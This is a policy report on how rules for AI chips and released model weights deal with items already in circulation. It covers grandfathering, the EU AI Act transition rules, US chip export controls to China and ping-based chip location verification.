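# Governing AI chips and released model weights already in circulation when the rules tighten

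## What is already out there, and why do new rules tend to miss it?

AI chips are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Governments have begun to regulate both. Their rules usually apply at one moment, when a company makes, sells or exports a chip or when a developer publishes a model. By the time a stricter rule takes effect, companies have already sold millions of chips and developers have already published millions of models. These chips and weights make up the installed base, and many rules do not address them.

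### How chips reach their users

The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They are expensive and use a lot of power. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on the industry, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single chip at full load. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on one job over fast network links. Such a group is called a cluster, and a data centre is the physical site, which may hold several. Each chip also runs firmware, low-level code that normally runs only if the chip's maker has signed it, so the maker keeps some influence over chips it no longer owns.

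A chip passes through several firms before anyone uses it. A company such as Nvidia designs it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs and joins each chip to fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. (Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.) The finished chip then often goes to a server assembler, which builds it into a machine and sells the machine, directly or through a reseller, to a cloud company or other end user.

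The firm that owns a chip is often not the firm that uses it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use to train and run their models; OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Outside investors may own part of a data centre, and lenders may hold the chips as collateral. A rule that puts duties on "the owner" therefore has to specify which firm it means.

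### How many chips there are, and who has them

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The number of physical chips is also roughly 20 million, but this is a coincidence, since many older and smaller chips count for less than one H100 and many newer ones count for more.

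That total is already out of date. Epoch AI reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, and its *Data Insights* gives a more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025. If the 2.6-fold rate held through 2026, the stock is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, though this is an extrapolation.

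Even the counts of AI chips are rough, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. The database covers the five largest designers, starts in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Ignoring retirements barely changes the estimate of total computing power, because recent chips provide most of it. The omission matters more to a regulator who wants a list of devices, since many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running.

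The stock is concentrated in both location and ownership. Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The 72% and 71% figures are close by coincidence, since American companies also build data centres abroad.

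So a government that could bind those five companies would reach most of the computing power. The other 29%, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, belongs to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and a large remainder that Epoch AI can only label "Other". These ownership figures also leave out chips that smugglers have brought into China, perhaps 660,000 H100-equivalents. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had mapped 86 sites that held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. A state with the power to demand records could presumably locate more than researchers working from satellite images and building permits.

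### How weights reach their users

Most people use hosted models, which they can reach only through the provider's servers. If the provider changes or withdraws one, it affects every user at once. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, so the provider's control over it ends when the weights are published.

Released model weights usually go from the developer to a hosting site, most often Hugging Face, and then to users' own machines. Many users then fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own examples), compress it to fit into less memory, or merge it with another model, and they often upload the resulting derivative models. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio now run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor their use. Some developers release compressed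 versions themselves, as the team behind the Chinese Qwen3.5 models did in February 2026.

Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025. Most are of little interest to a regulator. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on the site at over 200,000, and finds that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times larger than others. Five of those ten were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so the newer and more capable models spread fast.

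None of these figures gives the number of copies, and weights have no equivalent of the 20.2 million figure. Hugging Face can record how often users download a file from its own servers, but anyone with the file can share it another way, and a single download inside a company may serve thousands of employees.

The released models are also not far behind the best hosted ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at about four months since January 2026, and a later comparison limited to cyberattack and defence skills put it at six to seven months. If the gap stays that small and a rule governs only the leading hosted models, released models with similar abilities will be in circulation in well under a year.

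### What sets a rule off

Every rule has a trigger, the act that brings an item under it. The trigger largely determines whether the rule affects items already in circulation.

| Trigger | For a chip | For a model | Effect on the installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A factory makes it | A developer trains it | None |
| Sale or release | A supplier sells it | A developer publishes the weights | None, unless the rule also covers resale or re-upload |
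| Export | It crosses a border | Someone sends the weights abroad | Only if the item crosses another border |
| Transfer | It changes hands, even second-hand | Someone passes on a copy | When the item next changes hands |
| Possession | Someone holds it | Someone keeps a copy | Immediate, for every holder |
| Use | Someone runs it | Someone runs it or offers it as a service | Whenever someone uses the item |
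| Repair or modification | Someone services or updates it | Someone fine-tunes it | When someone next works on the item |

Lawmakers have practical reasons to prefer the top of this table. At manufacture, sale and export, the government deals with a few parties that keep records and want something it can withhold. One company manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and Nvidia accounts for about half the units sold. A possession rule would require the government to find every holder and prove what each one has.

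Rules for models follow the same pattern. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and places extra duties on its provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add that someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes objects that removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing power, so the modifications that pose the greatest safety risks fall below the threshold for significance.

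### An export ban, step by step

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing versions that fell within the limits, including the H20, and sold the great majority of them to Chinese companies. In April 2025 the US government extended its controls to the H20, then partly loosened them later that year.

Suppose a company in Shanghai took delivery of a thousand H20s in March 2025. The April rule covers exports and puts the duty on the exporter, so from April Nvidia needed permission to ship a second thousand. The company could still run the first thousand, move them to another building or train a model on them, because none of this is an export. American export law does cover some later transfers, such as re-export to a third country, but a buyer who keeps the chips makes no such transfer.

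The ban did affect new supply. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes a pause in Nvidia's official exports to China to the H20 controls, and reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power. But the chips already in China kept working. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built competitive models on a mix of pre-ban chips, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. CSIS takes this as evidence that controls delay China's progress without decisively blocking it. However, only the pre-ban chips illustrate the trigger problem. The smuggled ones show weak enforcement, which needs different remedies.

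Proposals for technical controls can have the same limit. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to carry security mechanisms, including a way to verify their location, before export. As introduced, that requirement covered future shipments but not the millions of chips suppliers had already delivered.

### Why chips and weights need separate treatment

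A chip is a costly physical object that someone can in principle count, and a seller who hands it over no longer has it. Its owner still depends on others for electricity, cooling, spare parts, and software and firmware updates. Chips wear out, although how quickly is disputed, and they lose their commercial edge before they fail. For Nvidia's V100 and later leading designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Electricity use adds to the pressure to replace old chips, since Nvidia's 2024 B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its 2020 A100. Even so, older chips remain in wide use for less demanding work.

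Weights have none of these dependencies, apart from needing some hardware to run on. They do not decay, and copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button", because once a developer has published the weights, other people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely.

Released weights can also become more useful with age. A user can connect an old model to a search engine or a program that runs code, giving it abilities that its developer never tested. Users can also train the model further, which is called post-training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Computation per dollar doubles roughly every 2.5 years, so the same model also gets cheaper to run. A safety test on the day of release may therefore understate what people can do with the same weights two years later. A chip, by contrast,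 is already close to the highest peak speed it will ever offer when it is sold.

### The options

Governments that tighten a rule can deal with items already in circulation in several ways. They can exempt them (grandfathering), either permanently or until a fixed end date (a sunset). They can try to locate chips that suppliers have already sold. They can have holders move chips to, or register them in, declared facilities that inspectors can monitor (chip consolidation). They can have chips slowed or switched off from a distance (remote disablement). They can press makers to stop providing updates, repairs and parts for old items. They can organise a recall, in which holders return, replace or stop using their items, and can buy the items back as part of it. Or they can leave items in place and limit what holders may do with them.

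## What happens if existing chips and models are simply exempted?

Governments usually grandfather existing items, meaning they exempt them from the new rule, either outright or on conditions. An exemption is easy to write into law, and it spares the government from having to find every holder. The problems come later, because owners change their behaviour once old and new items face different rules. Economists have studied those changes for decades, mostly in coal-fired power stations and cars. Much of what they found applies to chips, but less of it applies to model weights.

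### Four forms of exemption

The simplest exemption is permanent. The H20 chips already in China when the April 2025 controls began have one in practice.

A sunset ends the exemption on a date the law sets in advance, so owners have time to comply or replace what they have. The EU has given providers of older general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, until August 2027 to comply.

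An exemption can also lapse when, for example, the owner sells the item or changes it so much that it is in effect a new one. Under American air-pollution law, old power stations lose their exemption when they undergo a major modification.

Under a cap, the government registers every exempt item and then closes the register, so the number can fall but never rise. The United States did this with privately owned machine guns in 1986.

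All four could work for chips in principle, but they suit weights poorly. A register cannot cap the number of copies of a file that anyone can copy for free. A sunset can bind the developer, but when the date arrives the government has no list of the people who downloaded the files.

### Why governments exempt old items

American law very often sets easier standards for older equipment. Stavins (2005) explains why in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. Building a control into new equipment is often cheaper than adding it later, and changing the rules after someone has invested seems unfair. Existing owners also have more political influence than future ones. Stavins cites California's car owners, who organised in the 1960s and defeated a requirement to retrofit their cars.

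Congress heard similar arguments in 1977, when it tightened air-pollution law and exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), the rationale was that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment, and that companies could install controls more efficiently while building a plant.

These arguments also apply to chips. A company that bought H100s in 2022 relied on the rules of that year and cannot recover the money if a later rule makes the chips unusable. A designer can add a security module to next year's chip far more easily than anyone could fit one to the millions already in servers. A government that exempts existing chips may be able to pass a rule that the largest owners would otherwise block.

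Some owners of exempt chips may even want stricter rules for new ones. Stavins explains that a strict standard can restrict an industry's output and raise its prices, giving firms extra profits, or rents. Those profits last only if newcomers cannot easily enter, and a tougher standard for new plants keeps them out. If a chip rule raised the cost of new computing capacity, owners of exempt chips could charge higher prices without bearing that cost. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power would collect much of the gain. But they also keep buying new chips, which weakens the effect. Stavins notes that firms with no plans to expand benefit most from such barriers.

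### How exemption keeps old equipment running

Stavins explains the main economic objection with a simple model. A firm buys a machine for a price M. The machine earns a steady amount N each year, while its upkeep C(t) rises as it ages. The firm runs it until upkeep has eaten up the whole of its earnings, so at the retirement age T, N = C(T). In a competitive industry, lifetime earnings just cover the purchase price:

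∫₀ᵀ [N − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt = M

where r is the interest rate. Now suppose a rule raises M for new machines only. Firms will not buy new machines until N rises to cover the extra cost. But N also rises for the old machines, so their owners can afford more upkeep and retire them later.

If we ignore interest and assume upkeep grows by a fixed amount c each year, the equation reduces to T = √(2M/c). A $30,000 machine whose upkeep grows by $2,400 a year then lasts five years. If a rule adds 44% to the price of new machines, T rises to six years, even for exempt machines whose owners never paid the extra 44%. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a modest extra cost on new chips would extend the life of old ones only a little. A rule that made new chips very expensive, or unobtainable for some buyers, would extend it much more.

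The economist Howard Gruenspecht showed in the early 1980s, in work that Stavins reviews, that exempting existing cars from stricter emissions standards can raise total emissions for some years. An owner scraps a car when a repair would cost more than it would add to the car's value. Suppose a car is worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap, and needs a $900 repair. The repair would add only $800, so the owner scraps the car. If stricter standards make new cars more expensive, more people want used ones, and the same car might be worth $1,200 in working order. The repair now adds $1,000, so the owner keeps the car on the road, where it pollutes more than a new one would.

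The US Clean Air Act is the best-known case. Its New Source Review programme, which grew out of the 1970 act, required new coal-fired plants to install costly pollution controls, while a grandfathering clause exempted existing plants. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, point out that owners might respond by keeping older, dirtier plants in service longer or running them harder. Huber (2019) calls the exemption the most notorious example of over-generous relief for existing assets. Across the studies that Stavins reviews, rules of this kind delayed the replacement of old equipment, raised the total cost of cutting pollution and, in some cases, slowed environmental progress.

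A plant lost its exemption if it underwent a major modification, and this condition created its own problems. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, Stavins describes long legal disputes over whether particular maintenance work counted as a major modification. Some owners put off maintenance to keep the exemption, which made their plants less reliable. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) found that a Bush administration policy loosening the test encouraged some useful modernisation but discouraged other modernisation that would have happened anyway. They argue that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness does not justify it.

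Chips differ from power stations in two ways that weaken the analogy. Stavins notes that the problem is worst for things that deteriorate and go out of date slowly, such as power stations and buildings, but chips go out of date quickly. Gruenspecht's perverse result also depends on newer models being cleaner even without the rule, whereas new chips are no easier to monitor than old ones unless a rule or a manufacturer makes them so. Keeping an old chip for an extra year therefore delays the benefits of a rule, but does not by itself increase unmonitored computing power beyond what it would be without the rule.

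### Registering old items and capping their number

The American freeze on machine guns avoided one weakness of the Clean Air Act exemption, because the government knew which guns were exempt. Federal law had required owners to register machine guns since 1934. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 banned private possession of any machine gun not lawfully held before 19 May 1986, the day the act became law. Owners can still sell the older guns, but each sale needs federal approval.

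The number of guns that private citizens may buy has stayed below 200,000. The fixed supply has raised prices, and registered guns now sell for tens of thousands of dollars, many times what police forces pay for comparable new ones. At those prices owners have a strong incentive to repair guns rather than scrap them, so the stock shrinks very slowly.

The freeze also led manufacturers to register as many guns as they could in the five weeks after the House of Representatives approved the ban on 10 April 1986. A government can prevent such a rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did this by recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967.

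A government would need a register of AI chips before it could cap the number exempted. The machine-gun register was 52 years old when Congress closed it, and no country has a comparable list of AI chips. If a government opened a register and closed it at the same time, it would exempt the owners who came forward, but the chips that worried it most would probably be missing from the register.

### How quickly exempt chips become a small share

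Supporters of exemption argue that old chips will soon stop mattering. Gomes argues that a regime only has to govern the computing power entering the market, because the ungoverned share will fall as governed chips accumulate. Gomes compares this with the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, which also allowed years of transition.

The argument depends on how fast sales grow. Suppose yearly sales, measured in computing capacity, have long grown 2.5-fold a year and continue to do so. If last year's sales were 100 units, sales in the two years before that were 40 and 16, and so on. The total stock is then about 167 units. Next year's sales will add 250 units, bringing the stock to about 417. If the rule takes effect today, exempt chips fall from 100% of capacity to 40% in a year. Their share keeps shrinking by the same factor, to 16% after two years and about 6% after three.

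This assumes that nobody retires a chip, and the evidence on how long chips last is indirect. In their 2025 accounts, Microsoft and Google spread the cost of servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five. These are estimates, and companies have a motive to make them long because that lowers the yearly expense. Some investors argue that two or three years is more realistic. Nvidia's finance chief, who also has a motive to favor long estimates, told investors in November 2025 that A100 chips from about six years earlier were still fully in use. Epoch AI's 3.9-year median understates working life because it counts only the time until the last frontier model was trained on a chip. Five years is a reasonable central guess.

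If chips are retired after five years, the exempt shares barely change, to 39%, 15% and 5% after one, two and three years. Most chips are young because the stock grows so fast, and sales from the last two years make up about 84% of capacity. Three years after the rule, about 85% of the exempt capacity would still be running. If chips last only three years, the shares are 36% after one year and 10% after two, and the exempt chips are gone after three.

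Slower growth matters much more. The table starts from the same stock, built up by 2.5-fold growth, and varies what happens after the rule. The first figure in each entry assumes no chips are retired, and the figure in brackets assumes chips last five years.

| Yearly sales after the rule | Exempt share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5-fold | 40% (39%) | 16% (15%) | 6% (5%) |
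| Grow 1.5-fold | 53% (52%) | 31% (29%) | 19% (16%) |
| Stay level | 63% (62%) | 45% (44%) | 36% (32%) |

Exempting existing chips works worst alongside the strictest rules. Exempt chips become a smaller share of the total as new chips are sold, and those sales could be slowed by shortages of electricity or money, or by the rule itself. A light rule, such as a reporting duty on new chips, would hardly affect sales, so the exempt share would shrink quickly. A strict limit on new chips would slow that decline, and a complete halt to production would leave the exempt chips as the entire stock.

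### Why a small share can still be dangerous

The exempt chips' share of capacity falls because the total grows, but most of those chips keep running. The world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents today, extrapolating from Epoch AI's figures. If a rule exempted all of them and chips last five years, about 42 million would still be running three years later, though they would make up only 5% of capacity.

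The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a sense of what that capacity could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 H100s reach the threshold in about 29 days. One per cent of the 42 million would be 420,000 chips, which could reach it in less than a day, or ten times the threshold in a week. They would have to be in one cluster, or in a few well-connected ones, which is much harder to arrange than owning the chips, but a cluster of 10,000 would be enough to pass the threshold in a month.

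A world average also doesn't show who holds the exempt chips. Dilution works where owners keep buying new chips that fall under the rule. There is no dilution in a country that cannot buy such chips or that makes its own without the required features. Gomes's argument assumes that all newly made AI chips come under the regime, a condition that Chinese production makes hard to meet.

A shrinking share of exempted models is even less reassuring than a shrinking share of exempted chips, because a newer, better-regulated model does nothing to weaken an old one. Exempting old models can still be tolerable if they are not very capable and defences against their misuse improve. That depends on which models were already public at the cut-off date, and partly on whether a government can limit their further training.

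### The EU's transition rules

The EU AI Act uses several forms of exemption at once. Article 111 contains its transition rules, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended them in July 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article as it has stood since 27 July 2026. In summary:

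| Already on the market | Before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Providers must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Same dates | Providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |
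| Components of certain large EU databases and IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

The act's outright bans, such as the new one on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, have no exemption for older systems.

Article 111(3) requires providers of older general-purpose models to "take the necessary steps in order to comply" by August 2027. A developer that published an open-weight model in June 2025, for example, must have a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data by then. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also document it, assess the risks and reduce them. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require the developer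 to retrain the model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but the developer must disclose and justify the gap.

Further training by the same developer does not end the grace period, because the European Commission (2025) counts everything the provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than about a third of the original training computation, which is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴. *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that such a company loses the grace period and must comply at once. Most fine-tuning falls well below that threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as its *General FAQ* notes, and only the EU's Court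 of Justice can settle what the act means.

All these duties fall on providers, so nothing changes for someone who only runs a downloaded copy at home when the grace period ends in August 2027. The two-year wait probably does little harm, since models from before August 2025 will be old by then and newer models have had no grace period. The Commission has been able to fine providers of newer models since 2 August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change this date.

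The omnibus changed much more for high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as biometric identification or in products that EU safety law already covers. It postponed the requirements for sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and for products to August 2028. The exemption's cut-off moved too, so every high-risk system that reaches the market in the extra time is also exempt. Under Article 111(2), exempt systems come under the act only if they are later "subject to significant changes in their designs".

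According to the omnibus's recitals, a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change. A company could therefore sell its first unit in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private customers for years. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then not improve the design, much as owners of old power stations had a reason to avoid upgrades. A similar rule for AI chips would exempt H100s that Nvidia had not yet made, so the exempt stock would grow after the rule took effect instead of shrinking as a share of all chips.

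### What American chip controls have done

American chip controls have in effect permanently exempted chips that had already reached China. The October 2022 rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China slower versions, the A800 and H800, until new rules covered those too in October 2023. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Each time, it required licences for later shipments but did not order Chinese owners to return, register or switch off the chips they had. The 2022 and 2023 rules even let some shipments already on their way go through. The exemption does not cover every later transfer, since some need an American licence, including certain transfers to another user in China.

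Buyers learned to expect further restrictions. In August 2023, two months before the United States restricted exports of the A800 and H800, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new rules. Chips that arrived before the restrictions stayed in use, and their owners had more reason to keep them running once replacements needed an American licence.

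## Can chips that have already been sold be located?

A government that wants to put conditions on exempt chips, or to notice when one crosses a border, has to know where they are, and it can often find out if the owner cooperates. The leading method locates a chip by timing its response to a message, and many chips already in use could probably support this after a software update. But a chip won't respond if its owner refuses the update or keeps the machine offline. The method is therefore much better at confirming that honest owners' chips are in the right place than at finding smuggled ones.

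### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification relies on a physical limit. Light covers about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so a signal needs at least one millisecond to travel 200 km. The check works as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker builds a secret key into the chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip can sign messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip.
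2. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back. It cannot prepare the reply in advance, because it has never seen the number before.
4. The server checks the signature and stops the clock. If the round trip took *t* seconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × *t* / 2 km away.

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 6 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 3 milliseconds each way. Light travels about 600 km through fibre in that time, so the chip is within 600 km. That circle includes Kuala Lumpur, so the reply time can't show whether the chip is there or in Singapore. But it excludes Hong Kong, which is some 2,600 km away and would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through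 fibre, which would widen the circle to only 900 km.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. Replies can be slow because cables take indirect routes, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark server. If a chip in a Singapore data centre took 30 milliseconds to reply to a nearby landmark, that reply could not rule out Hong Kong. Regulators would therefore need landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be, with several near borders, so that the circles of possible locations overlap in a smaller area.

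*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision of location verification methods at between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the technique. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A precision of 32 km is far too coarse to identify a building but usually good enough to identify a country.

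A regulator could get tighter estimates by assuming that signals travel at speeds typical of the public internet, well below the limit for fibre, but someone with an unusually fast private line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. IAPS warns that moderately and highly capable adversaries could still manipulate the results. Using the physical limit gives a wider circle but removes this weakness. Protecting the key is a separate problem, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

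### What a chip's location does not reveal

A chip's timed reply does not show who owns the chip, who is using it or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The timed reply would be the same in both cases. The US Commerce Department is trying to address this with other rules. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries.

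Chips in a crate or warehouse cannot respond to location checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing these responses gives little visibility before a chip is installed. Smugglers can divert a chip at any point between the designer and the user, and if they did so before installation, a regulator would learn only that an expected chip had never begun to respond.

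### Which chips already in use could support it

To be located by a landmark server, a chip needs its own secret key, an internet connection and software that answers the server. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia's chips already have the communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. Nvidia has also built unique keys into its data-centre chips since the H100 in 2022, mainly for remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and shows what software it is running. Support is strongest in the newer Blackwell chips and weaker in older designs such as the A100.

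Recent chips provide most of the world's computing power, which makes the gap in older designs less important. Other chip designers would need their own versions. Google has kept most of its TPUs in its own data centres, so it already knows where they are.

Nvidia can write and sign an update that adds location tracking, but the company running the machines, which may not own the chips, has to install it. Smugglers will not do so voluntarily, and other operators may refuse because updating a large cluster interrupts paid work and can introduce faults. Some deliberately keep their clusters off the internet. Others fear that a tracking function would give attackers a new way in, or that a foreign government could later use it for something else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed.

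Voluntary installation therefore reveals little about the chips that matter most, because a missing reply is a useful clue only when nearly everyone takes part. Suppose that of a million exported chips, 20,000 are somewhere they should not be, and none of those answer location checks. If only a tenth of honest holders install the update, about 902,000 chips fail to answer, and 2% of those are in the wrong place. If 95% of honest holders install it, only 69,000 chips fail to answer, and 29% of those are in the wrong place. The rest would be honest holders' chips that are broken, retired or offline.

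### Nvidia's fleet software and the cost of a wider system

Nvidia already offers a partial way to locate chips it has sold. Fleet Intelligence, a free, open-source tool introduced in 2025, lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool assesses location from data that the servers report and from communication delays.

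On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, but it did not give a start date. Nvidia wants operators to be able to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

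The tool now covers more than 100,000 chips, about 1% of those Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Most users so far are customers who chose to install it, so its use has been a good test of the engineering but offers little evidence of how the system would cope with people trying to defeat it.

Nvidia's control over future supply gives it some power over chips it has already sold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the monitoring tool if doing so helped customers get approval for chips, but he worried that the new rules would slow down business with customers who had already passed proper checks. This pressure works on companies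 that want to buy from Nvidia again, but a company that buys through smugglers has no partner status to lose.

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system to check that chips are not in restricted countries would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the release price of 30 H100s. Its paper used real internet timing data for Japan and China to illustrate how a regulator could check an owner's claim about a chip's location, but it did not test the method on AI chips. Following up the alerts would probably cost far more, because someone has to find out why each chip did not respond. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

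### How CSET compared the methods

The most thorough comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that there are five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. The table combines CSET's verdicts with weaknesses that IAPS has described.

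| Method | How it works | Verdict or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and checks the chips | Meets all four criteria, but each visit costs money |
| Mail-in inspection | The holder sends hardware to an inspector | Not secure enough |
| Video inspection | The holder shows the chips on camera | Not secure enough; the holder could stage or fake the video |
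| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the holder's chips | Not secure enough |
| Geolocation by GPS | The chip reports a position from satellite signals | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, which also reach data centres poorly |
| Geolocation by network | The chip's network connections suggest where it is | Relies on infrastructure that others can manipulate |
| Geolocation by ping | Landmarks time the chip's signed replies | Meets all four criteria, within limits |

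CSET concluded that only physical inspections and timed replies qualify. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. In the simulations, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies, mainly because a network of landmarks can serve additional chips cheaply, whereas inspectors must travel to each new site. CSET's companion article on costs recommends combining timed replies with a small number of inspections.

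The simulation shows which method is cheaper per detection, but does not establish that either is worth paying for. The paper predicts that location verification will help by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, but says its "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. He thinks preventing all smuggling is impossible and that enforcement should aim to find and break up large smuggling rings.

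For chips already abroad, the cost advantage of remote checks also depends on whether operators install the update. Where they have not, or where a cluster is offline, only inspection works of the two methods. Inspection needs no key or firmware, so it suits old chips as well as new ones, but inspectors need a record of where each chip is supposed to be. Finding undeclared sites is part of the search for hidden chips.

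### Why a register matters as much as the signal

Knowing that a chip is within 600 km of Singapore is useful only if someone knows where it should be. IAPS describes a register that would record each chip's serial number, buyer and installation site, and argues that combining it with timed replies would make large-scale deception much harder.

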